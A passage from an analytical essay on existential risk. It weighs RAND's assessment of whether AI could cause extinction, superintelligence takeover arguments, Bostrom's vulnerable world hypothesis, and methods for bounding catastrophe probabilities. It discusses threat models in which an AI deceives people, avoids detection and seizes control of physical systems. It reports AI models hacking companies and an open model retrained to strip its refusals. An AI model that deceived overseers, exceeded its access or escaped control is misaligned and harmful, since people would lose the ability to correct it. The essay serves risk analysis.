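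Disease worried the team more. An infection that killed 99.99 per cent of the world's 8.3 billion people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An attack would have to kill more than 99.9999 per cent to leave fewer than 5,000. The team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably be almost 100 per cent lethal, and that an AI could spread them around the world quickly. But some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them after most of the people who kept its power supply running had died. RAND could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, and did not rule it out.

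People could escape ordinary warming by moving towards the poles, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic people produce each year, would leave nowhere habitable. According to The Sociable, RAND called this a true extinction threat and a potential refutation of its hypothesis, but found it unclear how AI would help cause it.

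That amount of gas looks too small. Vermeer's article doesn't name the gases, but sulphur hexafluoride is among the most powerful known. Four hundred million tonnes of it would make up about 15 parts per billion of the atmosphere and trap roughly 9 extra watts per square metre. Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 4 and warms the planet by around 3 °C, so the gas would cause about 7 °C of warming. Billions of people might die, but the coldest regions would probably remain habitable. Making the whole planet uninhabitable would seem to take several times as much gas, unless a hot climate amplifies warming much more strongly than the present one.

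The team concluded that an AI would fail unless it had all of the following:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems involved, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection
- the ability to keep running without human maintenance.

Vermeer accepts that someone could create such an AI, perhaps unintentionally. RAND also considered combined attacks, in which nuclear strikes on surviving towns could make up for a less lethal disease. Even a viable group of survivors would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

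Vermeer says that none of these scenarios could happen by accident, but his claim covers only the methods the team examined. If machines covered the planet with factories and overheated it, as MIRI fears, they could kill everyone without having that as a goal.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objected that the study gave no reason why a superintelligence would limit itself to three familiar methods. It also argued that a conqueror does not need to kill everyone first. In 1940 the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI that gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time.

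The order of events matters, and permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. But the number of people killed in the bombing of Rotterdam is a poor measure of the power needed to conquer a country. The Dutch surrendered to an invading army that could have bombed other cities, and an AI would first need to pose an equal threat. When a reader of the reply asked for a concrete example of how an AI would kill people, the answer was that a ruler could make part of the population kill the rest. This is possible, but it assumes the ruler already has that power.

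### From intelligence to physical power

MIRI suggests imagining a superintelligence as, at the very least, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than normal humans. It claims that such a nation would make two hundred years of scientific progress every week. At that speed, a week would allow about 192 years of thinking, but progress also depends on tests. MIRI acknowledges this problem, noting that a car a hundred times faster would not let anyone shop a hundred times faster, because of traffic and the time spent in the store.

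One can estimate how much the tests would matter. Suppose a share s of research time goes on experiments that cannot be hurried, and thinking becomes k times faster. Research as a whole then speeds up by

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Thinking ten thousand times faster would make research about twice as fast if experiments took up half of research time, ten times as fast if they took up a tenth, and a hundred times as fast if they took up a hundredth. Faster thinking alone could therefore speed up progress by far less than a factor of ten thousand.

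MIRI expects a superintelligence to spend a smaller share of its time on experiments. Engineers who design space probes plan carefully and use simulations because real tests are slow and expensive, and a very fast mind could treat every project that way. It could also favor tiny machines or microbes, which allow quicker experiments, and run many experiments at once if it had enough equipment.

Simulation works for space probes because people have tested the physics involved for centuries. It is less reliable where the theory is incomplete. The designers of Castle Bravo relied on calculations, and the bomb released about two and a half times as much energy as they predicted. For unknown physics, a simulation can only work out the consequences of a guess, and someone still has to build the apparatus to test that guess.

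AI has so far made much of its most impressive progress where computers can test the answers or laboratories have already supplied the data. AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human Go player in three days by playing millions of games against itself, which it could do because a program can apply the rules perfectly. Programs that predict protein shapes were trained on structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. AI systems can now produce new mathematical proofs, and a computer can check some of these line by line. Two AI systems helped Strumia with his scheme for triggering vacuum decay, but nobody has tested the scheme.

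*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial published in 2026, tested whether novices could put AI advice to use in the laboratory. The 153 participants attempted tasks that together resembled part of the work of making a virus. Some could use AI chatbots, and the others had only the internet. About 5 per cent of the chatbot group completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chatbot group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks.

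So few people completed the sequence that the trial could have missed a modest benefit. The chatbots were also mid-2025 models, and a superintelligence would probably look for helpers more skilled than novices. The result supports Xing's view that laboratory work is hard even with good instructions, but it provides almost no evidence about what a much more capable AI could do with experts or robots.

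AI systems have acted more independently inside computer networks. In July 2026 a model that OpenAI was testing hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and CBS News reports that Anthropic and Meta soon acknowledged hacks by their own AI tools. A hacker can steal money and use it to hire people. Fridman thinks it would be much easier for an AI to manipulate humans than to take over robots, and Yampolskiy thinks manipulation would be enough to start the whole process. But a plan becomes harder to keep secret as it involves more people, and today's AI systems still depend on human workers for electricity and repairs. According to Axios, the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* found that current systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control.

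People might give a superintelligence physical power, so it might not have to steal it or trick anyone to get it. MIRI points out that companies build AI to have a large effect on the world, and so give it the access it needs. This seems the most plausible way for the second premise to come true. It would probably involve years of visible construction, giving people time to set limits. Elon Musk's Optimus robots have repeatedly missed their launch dates, and they do not yet build one another. If people did let machines run the factories, power plants and laboratories, a superintelligence could much more easily meet RAND's requirements for physical control and independence from human workers.

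### What the argument implies about black holes

Even a superintelligence with its own factories would need a reason and a method to make a black hole. The argument that it could use means nobody can foresee provides neither. Physicists have studied black holes for about a century, so a weapon people cannot imagine would not be a black hole. Someone who proposes a black hole has to explain where the machine would get the energy and how it would focus it. Crane and Westmoreland's black hole would take about as much energy as humans use in 90,000 years.

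Undiscovered physics might make black holes easier to create, make them harder to create, or have nothing to do with them. Nobody can rule out the first possibility, but that is no reason to think it more likely than the other two.

Any new theory would also have to agree with existing measurements, just as Einstein's theory of gravity gives almost the same results as Newton's for falling apples. Even if large extra dimensions made tiny black holes easier to produce, the survival of old white dwarfs would still be strong evidence that black holes made in a collider would not threaten the Earth.

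Assuming a more inventive superintelligence gives no more reason to expect a black hole either. If it had a hundred undiscovered weapons available, it would use a black hole only if that suited its purpose best, and people already know ways to kill that take far less energy. Someone could accept Hubinger's estimate and still think the chance of a black hole was less than one in a billion.

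## The general argument that some technology could end civilisation

The fear that a superintelligence will find an unknown weapon is one version of a broader worry that people will sooner or later invent something civilisation cannot survive. The cases examined so far are the obvious evidence for testing the broader worry.

| Case | Allowed by known physics? | Within reach of the Earth's resources? | Natural precedent | Accident or intent | Extent of the damage |
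|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignited atmosphere | No | No | None as hot, but huge bomb tests have not done it | Accident | Life on the surface |
| Collider black hole that grows | Only if gravity is much stronger at short distances and the hole is stable | Yes, if so | Cosmic rays, which old white dwarfs have survived | Accident | The Earth |
| Strangelet | Doubtful | Yes, if so | Cosmic rays hitting the Moon, a weaker precedent | Accident | The Earth |
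| Black hole made on purpose | Yes | No | No small ones confirmed | Intent | Global, or the whole Earth if the hole is heavy enough |
| Vacuum decay | Perhaps | Probably not | Cosmic rays, but only two or three particles at a time | Either | Everything the bubble reaches |
| Grey goo | Probably | Yes, if anyone can design it | Bacteria, which hunger and predators keep in check | Mostly intent | The living world |
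| Mirror bacterium | Yes | Yes, perhaps in 10 to 30 years | None known | Either | Many species, perhaps including people |
| Superintelligence using unspecified means | Unknown | Unknown | None | Either | Up to extinction or permanent loss of control |

In most of these cases, a small trigger would start a process that feeds on its surroundings, whether those are air, ordinary matter, empty space or living things. A black hole made on purpose is an exception if it is too light to grow, because it would mostly release the energy its makers put in. A superintelligence also differs, because it could switch to another method if one failed.

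Of the disasters in the table, only the mirror bacterium is clearly both possible and within reach of people on Earth, and it would leave the planet and probably much of its microbial life intact. Every disaster that would destroy the planet itself depends on unconfirmed physics or on far more energy than anyone on Earth has. Eight cases that people noticed because they were frightening can't establish a general rule, but they don't support the idea that the worst disasters are also the easiest to cause.

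### Four premises

Someone who makes the general argument can accept all of this, because a single technology would be enough, and it might be one that nobody has thought of yet. The argument has four premises:

1. Technologies that could end civilisation are possible.
2. If development continues, people will reach at least one of them.
3. Someone will then use it, or set it off by mistake.
4. Defences will fail.

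The main support for the premise that people will reach such a technology is Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, from *The Future of Humanity* (2009). The conjecture is that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. As instruments and understanding improve, a project that was once too hard may become so easy that even a tiny effort completes it. Decisions about research funding would then affect when a capability arrives, but not whether it does.

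Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop, however long people tried. A plausible example is an accelerator thousands of light-years long that collides particles at the Planck energy. People might also never develop a technology that they could have developed. Scientists who want to prevent mirror bacteria are hoping for this second outcome.

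The conjecture is about capabilities, such as being able to kill everyone, and a civilisation may have several ways to gain the same one. It therefore gives little reason to expect anyone to make a black hole if a disease would do as much harm. It also includes no date by which a capability will be gained, and Bostrom points out that a civilisation may have a capability without using it.

### The urn of inventions

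Ten years later, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it, either always or by default. People have not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck. If they do draw one, they can't put it back.

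Bostrom illustrates the idea with a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough.

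Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If the government had banned nuclear physics, some of the dismissed researchers would have worked out the reason. Nobody could have removed all the glass and metal from the world. In the more hopeful of Bostrom's two endings, people abandon the cities and live without electricity, under constant surveillance and frequent police raids. In the other, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

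The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, adds that nuclear weapons need surprisingly little energy. A kiloton is about 4 trillion joules, and that much electricity costs roughly $50,000. Bombs have stayed rare because the material for them is scarce, and a discovery could in principle have got round that. No discovery could get round the energy needed to make a black hole of a given mass, because energy is conserved.

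Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from committing serious crimes, and nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

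Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim that it is true. His threshold for devastation is far below extinction. It would be met by the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, about 1.2 billion today, or by a fall of more than half in world output that lasted over a decade. He mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis about existential catastrophe but doesn't rely on it. A person could therefore accept the vulnerable world hypothesis and still think technology poses little existential risk.

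### Four kinds of vulnerability

| Bostrom's name | What goes wrong | His example |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Easy nukes |
| Type-2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to hit back |
| Type-2b | Many people each gain from a small harm, and the harms add up | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
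| Type-0 | A technology that seems worth using has a hidden, fatal risk | A physics experiment that unexpectedly makes strangelets |

A technology's type can depend on the circumstances. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years to settle the question. Their leaders might have tested the bomb anyway, for fear that Germany would get one first. Igniting the atmosphere would have been an accident, but he would call it Type-2a because the race would have pushed them into taking the risk. He thinks a race to build superintelligence could work the same way, because a developer that waits may lose its lead to one that takes greater risks.

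In Type-1 cases, the danger depends on how easy the technology is to use and how much damage each use does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities might survive. If the same team could make a disease that killed billions after a single release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be at least 8,300 people today. Changing the minds of half of them would reduce the risk only slightly, because nobody knows whether a future technology would require one attacker or many thousands. Bostrom suggests treating each factor of ten in that range as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers prevents disaster only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one. On a logarithmic scale,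 a factor of two covers about 0.3 of a factor of ten. If the uncertainty spans three to six factors of ten, halving the residual therefore reduces the risk by 5 to 10 per cent, in line with Bostrom's own estimate.

### The arithmetic of repeated draws

If each invention has a chance p of being a black ball, and the draws are independent, the chance of at least one black ball in n draws is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for settlements that might trigger vacuum decay. If p is 1 per cent, the chance is about 63 per cent after 100 inventions and more than 99 per cent after 500. A commenter on *The vulnerable world hypothesis*, a forum discussion of Bostrom's paper, objects that the urn metaphor makes devastation seem basically inevitable, although Bostrom doesn't say that it is.

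The inventions may not be independent. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the urn contains no black balls, and a 50 per cent chance that 2 per cent of its balls are black. Each draw still has a 1 per cent chance of being black, but the chance of disaster in 100 draws is now 43 per cent. It never exceeds 50 per cent however many balls people draw, because there may be no black balls to find. Most of the uncertainty in this example is about whether the urn contains any.

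The chance that each invention ends civilisation may also change. If it starts at 1 per cent and falls by a twentieth with each invention, because people get better at recognising danger, the total risk never exceeds about 18 per cent. If it instead grows by a fiftieth with each invention, because inventions become more powerful, the total risk over 100 inventions is about 96 per cent. The 1 per cent is only an example, and nobody knows whether the real chance is rising or falling.

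Bostrom thinks the simple urn is misleading. He suggests imagining that the balls' textures give clues to their colour, which would let people avoid some dangerous inventions. He also imagines strings tying some balls together, so that a harmless-looking line of research might lead to a harmful one.

We can use history to put an upper limit on the chance that a new invention ends civilisation only if past inventions resemble future ones. If civilisation had survived a million comparable inventions, the chance per invention would be unlikely to exceed about three in a million, because at any higher rate the chance of surviving them all would be under 5 per cent. But surviving most inventions, such as a better bread oven, is no evidence about the danger of engineered diseases, and we have only a short record of inventions powerful enough to be relevant.

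### What survival so far can show

Humanity's long survival does suggest that the risk of extinction from natural causes is low. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) start from the fact that our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the chance of extinction is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). At one in 14,000 per year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be about one in a million, so they consider higher rates almost ruled out. At one in 87,000 per year, it would be one in ten, so they think the true rate is probably lower than that, or below about 0.1 per cent per century.

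The method covers every natural risk that has not grown since our ancestors' time, including risks nobody has discovered. An obvious weakness is that only survivors can do the calculation. If humans needed a long time to develop science, any human scientist would find a long record of survival, however dangerous the world was.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this observation selection effect matters by modelling several ways humans might have become able to study their own past. If that took a single chance step, the correction changes the limits by less than a factor of two. In a very dangerous world, most species that developed science would have done so unusually early, so their scientists would find a short record. The limits fail only if science always takes close to 200,000 years to develop, which the researchers consider implausible.

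None of this applies to new technology, because our ancestors did not face it. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. By the same formula, even a yearly extinction risk of one in 100 would leave a 44 per cent chance of surviving that long, so our survival is very weak evidence that the risk is small. There is no record for a technology that doesn't exist yet.

Natural events can be evidence that a new technology is safe if they involve the same process, as cosmic ray collisions do for particle colliders. Nielsen explains why this argument often fails for technology that someone designs. Water molecules can be arranged in an enormous number of ways, and almost none of them have occurred by chance in billions of years. Someone who understood water well enough could deliberately create a dangerous arrangement, if one exists. The machine that Strumia describes for triggering vacuum decay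 also depends on design achieving what chance is unlikely to.

### Is there a black ball at all?

The simplest objection to the first premise is that no such technology has yet appeared. Bostrom knows of no civilisation destroyed by its own inventions, although European ships and weapons were close to a black ball for the peoples of the Americas and Tasmania. Killing everyone is also very hard, as RAND's team found. But according to *Extinction of the human species*, further breakthroughs will probably make more devastating weapons possible.

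Nielsen calls the opposite possibility the Friendly World Hypothesis. This is roughly the idea that people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilisation close to inevitable, even if the world stays as poorly governed as it is now. He regards the friendly and vulnerable worlds as two ends of a range. He used to assume the world was friendly but now doubts it.

One of his reasons is that people might not notice a deadly possibility until they understand the science behind it. He imagines a planet with carbon dioxide air and magnesium sand, each grain protected by a thin coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would never have seen one. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, and once someone learned to make a little oxygen and a hot enough spark, a fire could spread across the planet.

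The example shows that a vulnerable world is possible, but it gives little reason to think ours is one. The Earth has had lightning, volcanoes and asteroid impacts for billions of years, and wildfires for more than 400 million, so a disaster that any strong spark could start would probably have happened already. This history doesn't cover conditions that only deliberate design could produce, and there is little evidence either way about whether those are dangerous.

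*Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom on the blog Overcoming Bias, raises another objection. People often say that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with bombs, germs or computer hacking, but the reply's writer has never seen anyone support this with a series of data. It is fair to ask for such data, though they might not give much warning, just as a graph of deaths from explosives up to 1944 would not have predicted Hiroshima.

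### Would anyone use it, and would defences fail?

Some people want to end the world. Nielsen's example is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists. Its leaders first predicted an apocalypse and then tried to cause one. Nielsen cites a historian's report that the police found enough sarin, a nerve agent, to kill over four million people, but the cult's attacks killed only dozens.

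The gap between those figures supports both sides. Even educated people with money can have the motive, but they can also have a terrible weapon and still mostly fail, because using it effectively takes further skill. The premise that someone will use a dangerous technology is therefore most plausible when the technology needs few people and little skill. A machine the size of the solar system would need so many cooperating builders that a secret group of fanatics could hardly finish it.

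The physicist David Deutsch, among the best-known optimists about defence, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that with the right knowledge people can solve any problem that the laws of physics allow them to solve, so they should try to learn quickly. Past experience gives this view some support. Nielsen estimates that for every lasting problem such as leaded petrol or asbestos, existing institutions largely overcame the early dangers of thousands of other inventions.

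But that record comes from problems that left people time to respond. The ozone hole grew over years, and governments agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible. Nobody could respond to vacuum decay once it had begun. Even for slower disasters, a defence can be much harder to build than the weapon it must stop, so general progress doesn't guarantee that the defence will be ready in time.

Bostrom therefore wants people to influence the order in which technologies arrive. His principle of differential technological development is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks. A similar programme, d/acc, from Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, favours defensive technology. Nielsen sees considerable overlap between the two, and says neither solves the problem that markets supply too little safety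 because everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay for it. He suggests studying a tax on dangerous AI, similar to a carbon tax.

Stopping technology altogether would be worse than slowing parts of it. Bostrom writes that a complete halt would require an end to inventive activity almost everywhere, and that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. The natural risk of human extinction is probably below 0.1 per cent per century, so a pause of a few decades would add very little natural risk. If the halt were permanent, even the lowest upper limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate, one in 870,000 per year, would allow a 68 per cent chance of extinction within a million years. Technology could prevent some of the natural disasters that might cause extinction, for instance by deflecting asteroids.

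Bostrom's shorter version of *The Future of Humanity* adds that the technologies behind the greatest risks could also reduce risks. For example, the biology that might help someone design a disease also produces vaccines. This argument, like the objection to banning nanotechnology research, is stronger against stopping a whole field than against a narrow limit such as the one proposed for mirror bacteria.

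### What superintelligence would change

The general argument does not require artificial intelligence. Superintelligence can't change which technologies are possible, but it could find one that could end civilisation much sooner, and make it available to people who could not have developed it themselves.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that people who discuss the danger from superintelligence focus too much on whether the machine will escape human control. He thinks the basic problem is the power it provides, which would remain even if every machine did exactly what its owner asked. Obedient machines would help doctors cure diseases, but they would also help a cult that wanted to spread one.

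Nielsen starts from the claim that any deep understanding of nature has both good and bad uses. Quantum mechanics led to modern electronics and much of modern medicine, but it also helped people build nuclear weapons. A machine that was good at discovering useful truths would therefore also be good at discovering dangerous ones. Its developers could train it to refuse harmful requests, but other people could copy the methods and leave out the refusals. He reports that the biologist Kevin Esvelt needed only a few hundred dollars to retrain an openly available model so that it gave far more help with pandemic agents. If dangerous knowledge is cheap to use, one unrestricted system could be enough to end civilisation.

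Nielsen concludes that much alignment work may backfire, because it makes AI more useful and profitable and so speeds up the arrival of dangerous capabilities without making the world better able to withstand them. He was less decided in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), where he called himself "genuinely torn" about whether people worried about extinction should do such work.

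Nielsen is right that obedience is not enough for safety, and his argument should also persuade people who find a machine rebellion far-fetched. But his conclusion about alignment doesn't follow as easily. If rebellion and misuse are both real dangers, work that makes rebellion less likely might be worth some increase in the risk of misuse, depending on how likely each is. One reader of Nielsen's essay suggested that developers could align a superintelligence to a broader principle, such as not developing technology faster than human institutions can handle it. That would help only if every sufficiently powerful system followed the principle, which brings back the problem of copies. The same reader also argued that AI systems already running the world's robots and infrastructure could kill people without inventing anything, so loss of control deserves separate attention.

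Nielsen's argument also depends on the first premise. He calls a cheap, easily made technology that could end humanity a "recipe for ruin", and acknowledges that nobody yet knows of one. If none exists, obedient superintelligences controlled by many different people could still cause wars and terrible crimes, but they could not give anyone a cheap way to end civilisation.

The speed of discovery may matter as much as what is discovered. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. Szilard thought of the chain reaction in 1933, and states opened the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons for signature in 1968. At ten times the speed, they would have had three and a half years instead of 35. Inventors of defences would work faster too, but voters, courts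 and diplomats might not. A tenfold acceleration is uncertain because some experiments can't be sped up, but even a doubling would leave governments much less time.

### Policing, world government and tyranny

Bostrom concludes that only two changes could give civilisation general protection against black balls. States would have to become extremely good at stopping individuals before they acted, and some global authority would have to be able to stop states.

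To show what the policing might involve, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI programs would check the recordings for suspicious activity and alert human officers, who could send a drone or the police. At $140 per person, the system would now cost about $1.2 trillion a year, or roughly 1 per cent of world output.

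Accuracy would be a harder problem than cost. If there were 8,300 plotters among 8.3 billion people, and the system wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000, it would flag 830,000 innocent people, or a hundred for every plotter. Bostrom thinks the public might accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people per plotter after losing a few great cities. If a single success could end civilisation and all 8,300 plotters tried once, the police would have to miss fewer than one attempt in about 80,000 to have a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all, and no police force comes close to that.

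Domestic surveillance would also do little about a Type-2a danger, in which the state itself has reason to attack. Bostrom notes that stronger states have historically been able to fight bloodier wars. A global authority could ban the dangerous technology and inspect everyone, but governments have failed at easier tasks. The two superpowers spent decades under the threat of nuclear war and still achieved only limited disarmament.

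Both remedies could help a tyrant. Bostrom accepts that surveillance could protect despotic regimes from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. In his earlier short essay, he noted that a single world order would have no outside competitors and might become immune to revolt. A permanent tyranny could itself be an existential catastrophe. The remedies are therefore worth adopting only if they prevent more risk than they create, and nobody can estimate either amount well.

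Bostrom's main reply is that a dangerous recipe could spread within days, whereas a surveillance system would take years to build, so he considers building one in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He recognises that this creates "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that a later government could switch on. He suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone could use it. He also argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. That could happen, but the first system might equally make the worse one easier to build.

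*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* rejects worldwide state surveillance even assuming black balls exist. The reply on Overcoming Bias warns more generally that extreme cases make bad law. Nielsen also calls an all-seeing regime a "fraught path", and wonders whether people could instead watch one another and their rulers, so that no government or company held all the power.

The technologies compared here call for much narrower measures than making everyone wear a camera. Inspectors could find an accelerator longer than the distance to the Sun without monitoring private homes. A mirror bacterium would require specialised laboratories and long stretches of synthetic genetic material, so governments could begin with the steps Bostrom recommends for biology in general, such as background checks on laboratory staff and closer monitoring of equipment and suppliers. Only a technology as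 cheap and simple as his imaginary glass bomb would require watching everyone, and no such technology is known.

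## How researchers estimate the probability of such events

How much surveillance or delay a dangerous technology justifies depends partly on how likely it is to cause a disaster. There are no past human extinctions to count, so researchers have to estimate the probability indirectly. They use physics to estimate the risk from particle colliders, and get extremely small numbers. They estimate the risk from AI mostly by asking people, who often give answers around 10 per cent. But the physical arguments may contain mistakes, and the people asked may have no good way of knowing the probability.

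### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

Suppose a report concludes that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the world. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the probability only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

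where P(X|A) is the probability of X given A. The report supplies only P(X|A).

In their example, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, there is a one in a thousand chance of disaster. The first half of the formula gives almost exactly one in a billion. The second half gives 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the report's figure had been 10 per cent, the same correction would have made almost no difference.

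To estimate how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues looked at retractions. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. In a statistical model, the estimated rate was between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal's papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Ord and colleagues treat this as a minimum, because many serious errors never lead to a retraction. They also cite hospital studies in which about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses were wrong, although the staff had strong reasons to get them right.

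These rates are only a rough guide to collider safety. Physicists check a famous safety report more carefully than most papers, and many mistakes don't change the main conclusion. For instance, Freitas's estimate of how long grey goo would need and the average in the survey on vacuum decay both seem to contain arithmetical errors, but correcting them doesn't change either argument much. But a long argument can go wrong in many places. In their 1999 paper on strangelets, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz use about 30 steps to argue that the risk is at most two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the risk they calculated.

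An error can be in the theory, in the model that applies the theory to a particular case, or in the calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory was incomplete when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. Ord and colleagues use Castle Bravo as their example of a failed model, but they rely on the explanation that Bates and Chadwick now reject. A calculation error caused NASA to lose a Mars spacecraft in 1999, when one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

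The hardest number to estimate is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails. Ord and colleagues admitted that nobody has much idea what it is for the Large Hadron Collider, so they worked backwards from a limit on expected deaths. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths among 6.5 billion people, the risk of disaster has to be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must then be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument, and concluded that CERN's 2008 report should not be the final safety assessment.

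Part of that further argument seems to exist for black holes. If the evidence from white dwarfs is flawed, a disaster would still require extra dimensions that nobody has found, and holes that neither evaporate nor stay charged. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for structuring their case so that each argument applies if the one before it fails. Three independent arguments that each had a one in a thousand chance of failing would have a one in a billion chance of all failing. But the arguments about black holes share some physics, so a single misunderstanding of gravity could weaken several of them at once.

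Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*. The total risk could be that low only if the chance of a mistake that hides a real danger were also below 10⁻⁴⁰, and nobody has a track record of reasoning that could justify such confidence.

The formula applies to Ord and colleagues' own paper too. Even if there were a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value, the risk in their example would still be about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure. They recommend having other people repeat the calculations independently, and setting up one team to assess the risk and another to argue that the danger is real.

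### What survivors can infer

As with natural extinction, the observation selection effect weakens any argument for safety that relies on our own survival. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates this with a simple model of one very destructive event, such as a huge volcanic eruption. Suppose the eruption had a 50 per cent chance of happening and, if it happened, a 90 per cent chance of preventing humans from existing. Out of 100 such histories, 50 have no eruption, and 5 have one but still produce humans. Only 5 of the 55 histories with humans, or 9 per cent, include the eruption, so people who judged the danger by their own past would greatly underestimate it.

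Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, looked for evidence without this bias. For black holes and strangelets, they used objects whose destruction would not have killed us. None of the other planets from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or strange matter in 4.6 billion years, and astronomers can see many stars more than twice as old.

This method doesn't work for vacuum decay, because nobody could see a bubble before it arrived. The two researchers therefore used the date when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If the decay destroys regions of space at a constant rate, the chance that a region survives for a time t is e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average time before it is destroyed. If τ were a billion years, each additional three billion years would make a region about 20 times less likely to survive. Almost all observers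 would then live on planets that formed much earlier than ours.

Tegmark and Bostrom combined this with an estimate of when habitable planets formed and ruled out a τ of less than 2.5 billion years with 95 per cent confidence, and less than 1.1 billion with 99.9 per cent confidence. The natural risk is therefore at most about one in a billion per year. They then assumed that dangerous collisions happen at least a thousand times more often in nature than in accelerators, which limits the risk from accelerators to 10⁻¹² per year.

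The bound holds only if the rate of catastrophe is roughly constant and the estimated history of planet formation is reasonably accurate. It also covers only experiments that occur naturally more often than people perform them, so Tegmark and Bostrom exclude nuclear war, engineered microbes and nanotechnology.

The physicist Adrian Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the Earth's formation date usually gives no evidence about how often such catastrophes happen. If a catastrophe can strike a planet only after it has formed, early and late planets are equally likely to survive long enough to produce observers. Kent is right about black holes, strangelets and asteroids. But a bubble of new vacuum would destroy a region whether or not planets had formed there, so Tegmark and Bostrom's argument still works for vacuum decay, the risk for which it is most needed.

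Kent's objection to the factor of a thousand is more damaging. That factor comes from the review of RHIC by Jaffe and colleagues, but the review's most cautious assumptions support a factor of only ten, which would make the limit for accelerators 10⁻¹⁰ per year.

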